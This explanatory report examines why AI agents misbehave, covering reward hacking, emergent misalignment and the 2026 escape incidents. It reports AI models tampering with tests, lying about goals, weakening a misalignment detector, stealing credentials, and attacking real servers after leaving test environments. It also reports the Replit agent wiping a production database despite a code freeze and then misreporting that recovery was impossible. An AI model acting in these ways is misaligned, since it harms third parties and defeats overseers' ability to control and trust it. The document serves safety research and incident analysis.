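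*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how training against power-seeking could go wrong. Seeking power often helps a model get results that graders reward, so punishing the cases they notice could teach the model to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is looking closely. Such training might still work, but this possibility makes good behaviour under observation weaker evidence that it has.

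### What the loop adds to the danger

A powerful AI system with bad aims would be dangerous even if people had built it slowly and by hand. Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement would make things worse.

The loop would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

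Recursive self-improvement would also give a single misaligned system a chance to corrupt every system that comes after it. In ordinary software development, a bad component stays in one product until someone copies it, but a model that trains its successor could influence all later generations. A later section examines whether flaws do pass on this way or whether developers catch them first.

Larger jumps between releases would take away chances to learn. People often find out what is wrong with a technology from the harm done by a moderately powerful version. If a company released a model every three months and progress ran ten times faster than today, each release would bring two and a half years' worth of progress at the present rate. A model whose failures would have served as a warning might never exist.

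By the same arithmetic, a rival three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. It could also make a dangerous system harder to control, because other companies' systems, which might help restrain it, would be much weaker.

Three of the four reasons would be worrying even if every model did exactly what its developers intended. The exception is the chance to corrupt successors, which requires a misaligned system. All four depend on how people run the process. Ord mentions monthly speed limits on capabilities, enforced pauses and bans on some approaches as possible responses. A pause between generations would restore some of the time for learning that a faster loop takes away.

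### Whether control is impossible in principle

Some writers argue that humans could never control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. If they were right, building one would be enough to cause a loss of control, and the premises about oversight and research speed would hardly matter.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) makes the best-known argument of this kind. It builds on the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for all programs. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would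 be wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that no program can perfectly predict harm:

1. Assume that a program called Harm exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation and then does something that harms people.
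3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T stops. So it harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm solves the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

To apply the result to superintelligence, they assume that the machine can simulate any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. They define containment as stopping the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. Doing this requires the answer that Harm was supposed to compute, so they conclude that nobody can compute a containment strategy.

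The proof is valid, but it reveals little about superintelligence in particular because it also applies to the software on a phone, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can prove in general that launching an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason for confidence. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that it isn't obvious whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. That worry is fair, but it concerns how such systems would behave, and the theorem doesn't support it.

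The main reply is that people can still prove some particular programs safe, even though no test works for all programs. A program that prints one word and ends obviously stops, despite Turing's proof about programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues give a harder example, "busy beavers", which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and when the paper was written, nobody had been able to show whether about 40 five-state candidates ran forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

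Containment is also easier if the controller is allowed to block some harmless actions. The definition requires it to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A stricter controller could allow only what it can prove harmless. It would block many harmless programs, but it wouldn't have to solve the halting problem. A controller also doesn't always have to predict what a program will do. In the HaltHarm example, it could let T run, however long that takes, and step in if the program reaches the harmful action. Real harmful actions aren't labelled, and recognising one in time may be very hard, but this is an engineering problem, and the theorem doesn't show that it is unsolvable.

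Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that it can't help with superintelligence, because a machine useful against epidemics or poverty has to run arbitrary programs and take the whole world as input. If they are right, making such a machine safe would make it much less useful. How much less is an open question that can't be resolved using the halting problem.

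Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result for arbitrary AI models but argue that developers could build systems from a finite set of operations they have already proved to be aligned. Safety would then come from the design instead of from later testing. They also propose requiring that the system always stop after a finite number of steps. This requirement removes the halting problem, although simulating the system in advance may still take far too much computation.

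Today's models are not built this way, because their behaviour comes from training. A proof would also need an exact definition of harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument. And a proof about a program holds only if the computer running it behaves as the proof assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment partly through previously unknown software flaws. The reply therefore defeats the absolute claim by showing that provable safety is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to achieving it.

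A more recent paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), adds two classic theorems. The first, Rice's theorem, extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program does, so no general method can certify that arbitrary programs are aligned. As the paper notes, the theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. Developers can check such facts, and some may be enough to rule out particular dangers. The second, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper concludes that an AI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it within a given system. That may well be so, but it would matter only if the statement that a particular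 AI is safe were among the unprovable ones, and developers could refuse to run any AI without a proof of safety.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case, drawing on arguments and evidence from several fields, that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled. He stresses that nobody has formally proved that control is possible. It's reasonable to put the burden of proof on a company that wants to build such a system, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. People also rarely have full control over anything complicated. They need to be able to correct, restrict or shut down a system before it does irreversible harm, and they could keep that ability even if the system surprised them every day.

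## Brittle optimisation as the explanation

No developer can write down everything people want from an agent, so training has to rely on a score that only approximates it. A strong enough search for high scores will find any gap between the score and the intention. People who favour this explanation therefore think that an agent that breaks into a stranger's server is probably repeating what scored well in training, or acting erratically in a situation unlike its training, rather than carrying out a plan against anyone.

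Brittleness covers two different kinds of failure. An agent may have learned a bad lesson and make the same mistake every time, or it may flail and make a different mistake on each run. Only a bad lesson can develop into misalignment.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If a school pays teachers by exam results, some will teach only what the exam covers, and results will rise without the pupils knowing more. Reward hacking is the version of this that occurs in model training.

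*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes reward hacking to compression. A score reduces the many things people want from an answer to a single number, so a good answer and a bad one can earn the same score. The survey calls reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising for such a score.

An experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026) suggests that "inevitable" may be too strong. The experiment trained models to answer science questions, with another model grading each answer against a checklist. One version, which imitated a teacher's answers before reinforcement learning, increasingly earned high marks by claiming to meet the checklist without providing the content. Late in training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for such language. When the same grader regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for claims alone, the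 model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another version, with a different warm-up before reinforcement learning, could have exploited the same weakness in the checklist but barely did, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

### A worked example

Take an invented agent whose job is to repair faulty software. It earns a reward of 1 if the software's tests pass and 0 if they don't. An honest repair works 30% of the time. The agent can also alter the tests so that they pass, which works 90% of the time. Suppose it begins by altering the tests in 10% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts:

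- 900 honest attempts earn 270 rewards.
- 100 attempts at tampering earn 90 rewards.

Tampering makes up 10% of the attempts but 25% of the rewarded ones. In the simplest kind of training, the next version of the agent copies the mix of behaviour in the rewarded attempts, so it tampers 25% of the time. Later versions tamper 50%, 75% and 90% of the time. The odds of tampering triple each round because tampering is rewarded three times as often as real repair work. After four rounds, the measured success rate has risen from 36% to 84%, while the number of real repairs per 1,000 attempts has fallen from 270 to 30. Other training methods also increase tampering, but more gradually.

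An agent must sometimes try tampering before training can reward and strengthen it. In *Countdown-Code*, a test set-up that records both whether the tests pass and whether the answer is right, models trained to imitate examples learned to cheat even when only 1% of the examples contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

Now suppose the developers add a checker that catches a share $d$ of successful tampering. If the agent simply gets nothing when caught, tampering earns $0.9(1-d)$ on average. That falls below the 0.3 for honest work only when the checker catches more than two thirds of cases. A fine $F$ lowers the bar. Honest work then pays better when

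$$0.9\,[(1-d) - dF] < 0.3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > \frac{2}{3(1+F)}.$$

The checker has to catch more than a third of successful tampering if the fine is 1, and more than a sixth if the fine is 3.

The checker must catch a much larger share of tampering when a task has no honest solution. Honest work then gets no reward, so without a penalty, tampering yields more reward on average unless the checker catches every case. Training on impossible tasks is therefore especially likely to teach cheating by accident.

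An average detection rate can also mislead. If the checker catches 95% of crude tampering but only 20% of subtle tampering, and there is no penalty, crude tampering yields an average reward of 0.045 and subtle tampering 0.72. Training would then replace crude tampering with subtle tampering. The developers would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the problem was going away.

Developers use checkers of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that inspected code that had passed its tests and gave zero reward to anything it classed as a successful hack. Its developers also graded each repair in a separate environment, so that the agent could not affect the grader by changing its own environment, and checked whether tasks that no attempt had solved were broken. In the example, separate grading lowers the 90% itself, which is safer than relying on the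 checker.

### Measuring the hot mess

The evidence about flailing comes mainly from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by systematically pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions further no goal. To find out, they gave the same model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

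Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance. *Incoherence* in this study is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

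On multiple-choice questions, a model assigns a probability to each option, and the split takes a different form:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $y$ puts all the probability on the right option, $f$ is the model's prediction on one run, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average over runs. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is a standard penalty for giving the right option too little probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

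The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All date from 2025 and are much weaker than the agents in the 2026 incidents. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

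The clearest result was that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Long reasoning usually goes with hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4.

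Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent, while on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

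Incoherent failures suggest accidents because a system secretly pursuing an outcome has to push towards it consistently, both over time and across its copies. Errors that point in a different direction each time lack that consistency. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. People could die in such an accident, but the AI would not be resisting correction.

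Averaging many attempts also reduces this kind of error. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo a sent email or a deleted file and try again.

The study gives little reason to worry less about reward hacking. An agent that alters the tests on every run is consistent, so its failure is bias. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious gap between what was measured and what was intended. They worry that where such a gap exists, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models get better at optimising the wrong objective. They conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more research.

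### What critics said of the measure

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, objects to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary speech implies an agent that can't get much done. On the paper's measure, a superhuman system with almost no bias and slightly more variance would score close to 1 while making hardly any errors, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. RobertM also notes that incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments.

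A co-author of the study accepted part of this criticism in the comments, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The team then revised its blog post. In another reply, the team defended the finding on length as extremely robust and argued that larger models were more incoherent in two of three settings. But those two settings were the toy experiment and a survey of people's opinions, which provide little evidence about language models doing real tasks.

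The finding on length also has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

The study's most serious gap concerns deception. A model secretly pursuing its own aim might answer test questions just as its developers hope, and its few errors would be ordinary slips. RobertM notes that such a model would look "incoherent" but friendly while anyone was measuring it. The study is therefore very weak evidence that no model has a hidden aim, though it is decent evidence about how models fail at hard questions they are trying to answer correctly.

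### Reading intentions into behaviour

A year before the incidents, AISI researchers had argued that other people's evidence for hidden aims was also weak. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examined research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers had reported feats such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. He may simply have learned that more signing brought the treat sooner, which the paper likens to reward hacking.

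They make four objections to the research on scheming:

- **It relies on anecdotes.** In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and deceived him about being a robot. The researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.
- **It often lacks proper controls.** One study reported that models can deliberately underperform, but it had told them to give wrong answers. The result fits equally well with models following instructions.
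- **It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming.** A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. If the conflicting instructions were about which dessert to recommend, nobody would see a threat to humanity.
- **It uses words such as "pretend" and "willing" too freely.** A model can play many roles, and an actor who plays a gangster has not revealed a wish to commit crimes.

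Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible. They accept that training with a badly specified reward tends to produce misaligned behaviour, and they ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs and to compare it with a suitable control. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may only partly reflect what produces its actions.

The 2026 incidents weaken the complaint about contrived scenarios, because nobody designed those tests to provoke an attack on a real company. The warning about written reasoning has held up well, since Anthropic relied on such reasoning to explain its own incidents and had to withdraw the explanation. The re-runs that led to the withdrawal are close to the controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

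But misalignment, in the sense used here, requires only a lasting tendency, so doubts about intention don't rule it out. If an agent tampers with tests wherever it finds them, its developers have a problem whether or not it intends to cheat.

### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, presents evidence that reward hacking, which might have stayed a narrow fault, can lead to *emergent misalignment*. This is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow.

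*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design of an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic's researchers told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, they gave it six tests of other behaviour, including whether it would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague.

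According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. Once, when asked about its goals, it reasoned that it should tell a plausible lie to hide its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers. When researchers asked it to help code the safety study itself, it built a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to deceive. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes the effect as strong and consistent across all the study's tests.

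They list three remedies that worked, including preventing the cheating and safety training based on people's ratings, provided it covers diverse situations. The standard form of this training was only a partial fix, because the model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

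The third remedy is *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reproduces such prompts, including one that tells the model cheating will help the developers understand their training tasks better. An opposite version warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so badly. In Anthropic's study, permission greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats despite a warning learns to break rules in general, whereas a model with permission learns only how to pass the tests. Anthropic uses the method when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

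In this study, the cause is the same as in the worked example, a strong search against an imperfect grader, but the result is a tendency to deceive and sabotage across situations, which is what misalignment means. In such a case, brittle optimisation explains where the misalignment came from, so the two explanations are not rivals. Fixing the grader would stop training from reinforcing the behaviour, but it might not undo what the model had already learned.

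### Attempts to repeat the result

The spread from cheating to other misaligned behaviour has been hard to reproduce outside Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues, at AISI, rebuilt the experiment with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three known hacks. Their models learned to cheat reliably when the prompt described the hacks, but misaligned behaviour was inconsistent. In the worst run that relied on documents alone, the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the six tests was 12.8%. Most of that came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The other three such runs in which models learned to cheat averaged 5.7% to 10.0%.

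The controls suggest that cheating wasn't the only cause of the misalignment. Two of the four models became measurably more misaligned from the invented documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. This had not happened in Anthropic's work. In the worst run, a comparison model given the same training with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

Yudelson and Ivanov removed the documents and the hints. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many coding tasks with exploitable graders and let the models find the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. Yet they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, apart from one kind of failure that Kimi had shown before training. A severe warning against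 cheating, which should have made matters worse on Anthropic's account, had almost no effect.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and no general disposition. The invented documents may matter because they present reward hacking as a single trait, which a model might associate with a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also concede that their training may have been too weak, though they showed that both models could become broadly misaligned by imitating bad examples. A commenter on their post mentions several earlier unpublished attempts that failed, which would mean that the published record overstates how easily learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment.

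### Models that aim to please the grader

A later experiment at Anthropic produced a middle case. Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments they knew were exploitable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what normal training would produce without serious efforts to prevent cheating.

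Hacker-Opus behaved very badly whenever it could see a score to maximise. In a simulation modelled on AISI's incident, it attacked outside infrastructure even after describing the infrastructure as real. In another, based on the Hugging Face attack, it stole credentials and tried to take over the grader. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. But where there was no clear grader, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or interest in rewards beyond the current task.

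OpenAI calls this pattern *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. Training versions of several leading models already reason openly about what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether this behaviour extends beyond the specific exploits a model has learned. It gave models new beliefs about what graders prefer, using documents that never mentioned those exploits. Models with a history of reward hacking changed their behaviour more in response, and GPT-OSS 120b changed much more than Kimi K2.5.

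A reward-seeker is too consistent to be a hot mess, since it pursues a score through long sequences of harmful actions. It also lacks the lasting private aim that would lead it to resist shutdown for its own sake or build that aim into its successor. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether a model wants approval as an end or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that current models probably try to please the grader without ulterior motives. That would limit the danger but not remove it, because taking over a grader or evading a monitor can be useful even within a single task.

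People disagree about whether released models are like this. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that an agent that always sought reward would be far more annoying and less useful than the models people work with every day. A reply objects that this gives too much weight to one person's experience, and that others find current models quite misaligned. Everyday experience may not settle the question, since Hacker-Opus also seemed fine in ordinary alignment tests, and one of its creators wrote that it was "very hard to tell" from them that anything was wrong.

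## Faulty infrastructure and the difficulty of safe engineering

A model can reach someone else's server only if its test environment leaves it a way out, whatever it has learned from its graders. One explanation of the 2026 incidents is therefore that the environments had open network connections and overly broad permissions, and that too few people checked what agents did. A related explanation is that even capable companies should expect to make such mistakes when they build complicated systems quickly.

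If the mistakes were isolated, closing the gaps should be enough, but if they came from how companies build and supervise these systems, new gaps will keep appearing.

### Anthropic's explanation of July 2026

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it through a task. Anthropic added that the line between the two kinds of failure is not perfectly sharp.

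Anthropic reasoned that the models had done what the exercise asked. They had been instructed to attack something, as in any capture-the-flag task, and had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access. Such tests commonly include realistic details, so realism alone did not clearly show that a target was real. The models went through an open connection and then used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

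Anthropic also said that it and its partner, Irregular, could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watched the logs in real time, and read transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring, better investigation tools, and stricter checks on its vendors.

Faulty infrastructure explains how the models reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. In July, Anthropic conceded that the effort one model put into publishing a malicious package fell short of ideal behaviour. By the end of August, it had named two alignment problems alongside the operational ones.

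The changes Anthropic described on 31 August are more specific. It had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to add others:

- **Isolation:** tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- **A rehearsal:** the model first tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
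- **Solvable tasks:** testers confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for other routes.
- **Instructions about limits:** a prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- **Live monitoring:** a monitor that knows the limits of the exercise ends any run that breaks them and alerts a person.

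A prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet access. If somebody has left a connection open and the model finds it, the instruction still applies, whereas the false claim would leave the model to guess what the contradiction means.

### More environments than people could check

A shortage of review capacity was already causing problems at Anthropic before the incidents came to light. By spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and graders used in training, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each environment that the automated review flagged, and faults began to appear faster than they were fixed.

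In April, Anthropic froze changes to these training environments for roughly a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable graders and broken tasks. It also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated system's warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

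These faults connect the infrastructure explanation to brittle optimisation, because a broken task is an engineering mistake that can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect quality control contributed to the incidents.

Anthropic had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Adding staff would help only if somebody recognised where the danger was.

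### The Replit database

An earlier failure happened in everyday use, not in a hacking exercise. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose customers describe the software they want and let the agent write and run it. Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody changes the software, and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

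By Lemkin's account, the agent also told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked.

The agent could write directly to the *production* database, which serves the application's real users. Software teams ordinarily keep a separate *development* database for experiments, so that a programmer's mistakes there don't affect production, and changes reach production only after tests and review. Teams also enforce a freeze by withdrawing permission to make changes, but Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat.

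Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said such a deletion should never be possible. The company announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. These measures follow the old security principle of *least privilege*, which is to give a person or program only the access its task requires.

Separate databases would have prevented the loss, so the infrastructure account explains it well. But the agent also broke an explicit instruction and gave its user false information about the repair. Lemkin had stated his limits plainly, unlike Anthropic, whose prompts had set no limits on where Claude could look. His case suggests that written limits are a weak safeguard unless technical limits back them up.

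### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he drew on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, in which several small faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other readings misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

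Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from two properties of the system, even if they are rare:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators cannot readily see or understand.
- **Tight coupling:** one step follows another quickly, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

Perrow classified universities as complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department rarely disrupts another, and dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple. He expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and warned that extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding parts that interact.

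The tests of 2026 were complex in this sense. In both OpenAI's and AISI's tests, agents that ran separately could still build on one another's work, through a shared message board in one case and leftover accounts in the other.

Tight coupling describes AI testing much less well. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, but staff can stop an AI test at almost any moment without causing harm. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of noticing a problem. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks. People had time to act in July, so it is hard to argue from Perrow's theory that the Hugging Face attack was unavoidable.

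The coupling does become tight once an agent's actions reach the outside world. Fifteen systems installed Claude's malicious package in about an hour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A response that took the full hour could have come too late to prevent any of the fifteen installations. The classifier that Anthropic built after its incidents is better suited to this kind of harm because it blocks a suspicious action before it runs, provided that it detects the action.

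Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues disputed Perrow's pessimism. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and staff who report small errors early. AI companies can copy those habits, but they may replace the model at the centre of their system several times a year, while a carrier's crew practises for years on equipment that changes slowly.

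### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a more useful way to examine the incidents. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents happen when an organisation fails to enforce the constraints that keep a system safe. A constraint might be that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, or that a test agent must not contact outside computers. Each level of an organisation imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback to know whether they are met.

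On this view, an accident can happen without any part failing. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way in 1999. Its landing legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and software worked as designed, but nobody had required the software to ignore that early signal.

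Investigators using Leveson's method also examine the picture of the system that each decision-maker, whether a manager or a computer program, was acting on. A wrong picture can lead to a harmful decision that seemed sensible at the time, so investigators ask why the picture was wrong and what feedback would have corrected it.

Her scheme can be applied to the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. The facts below come from the accounts Anthropic published in July and August.

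| Level | Constraint needed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's management | Treat tests of models without cyber safeguards as dangerous operations | The company's security effort in the spring missed evaluations |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Agree whether the environment is online, and check | The companies misunderstood each other, and neither knew of the connection |
| Test design | Keep fictional targets distinct from real ones and state what is off limits | The target had a real website's name, and the prompt set no limits on where to look |
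| Network | Block traffic to outside systems | The connection was open |
| Monitoring | Stop a run that leaves the exercise | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Model | Stop on recognising a real system | Claude recognised the system as real in all four runs and carried on |

The open connection is only one row of the table. Blocking it would have kept the agent away from the real company, but so would a working constraint at any of several other levels. The row about the two companies may be the most revealing, because both misunderstood the situation and nothing corrected them for months, not even a complaint from a victim. A full analysis using Leveson's method would continue up to regulators and lawmakers, whom Anthropic's accounts leave out.

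The scheme is more useful for finding repairs than for choosing between explanations. Training is also a way of constraining an agent, so misalignment fits the last row as easily as a simple misunderstanding. Someone convinced that the model was at fault could accept the whole table.

### Capable agents that remain unreliable

Engineers can build safely around a component with known weaknesses, but this is much harder if the component behaves differently each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how dependable agents are, separately from how often they succeed. It cites the Replit deletion as an example of the gap between test results and performance in real use.

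They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The τ-bench tasks simulate customer service for an airline. The team used only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

The study uses twelve measures in four groups:

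- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

The main measure of consistency shows why average success is a poor guide. If $s_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeed, then over $n$ tasks it works out as

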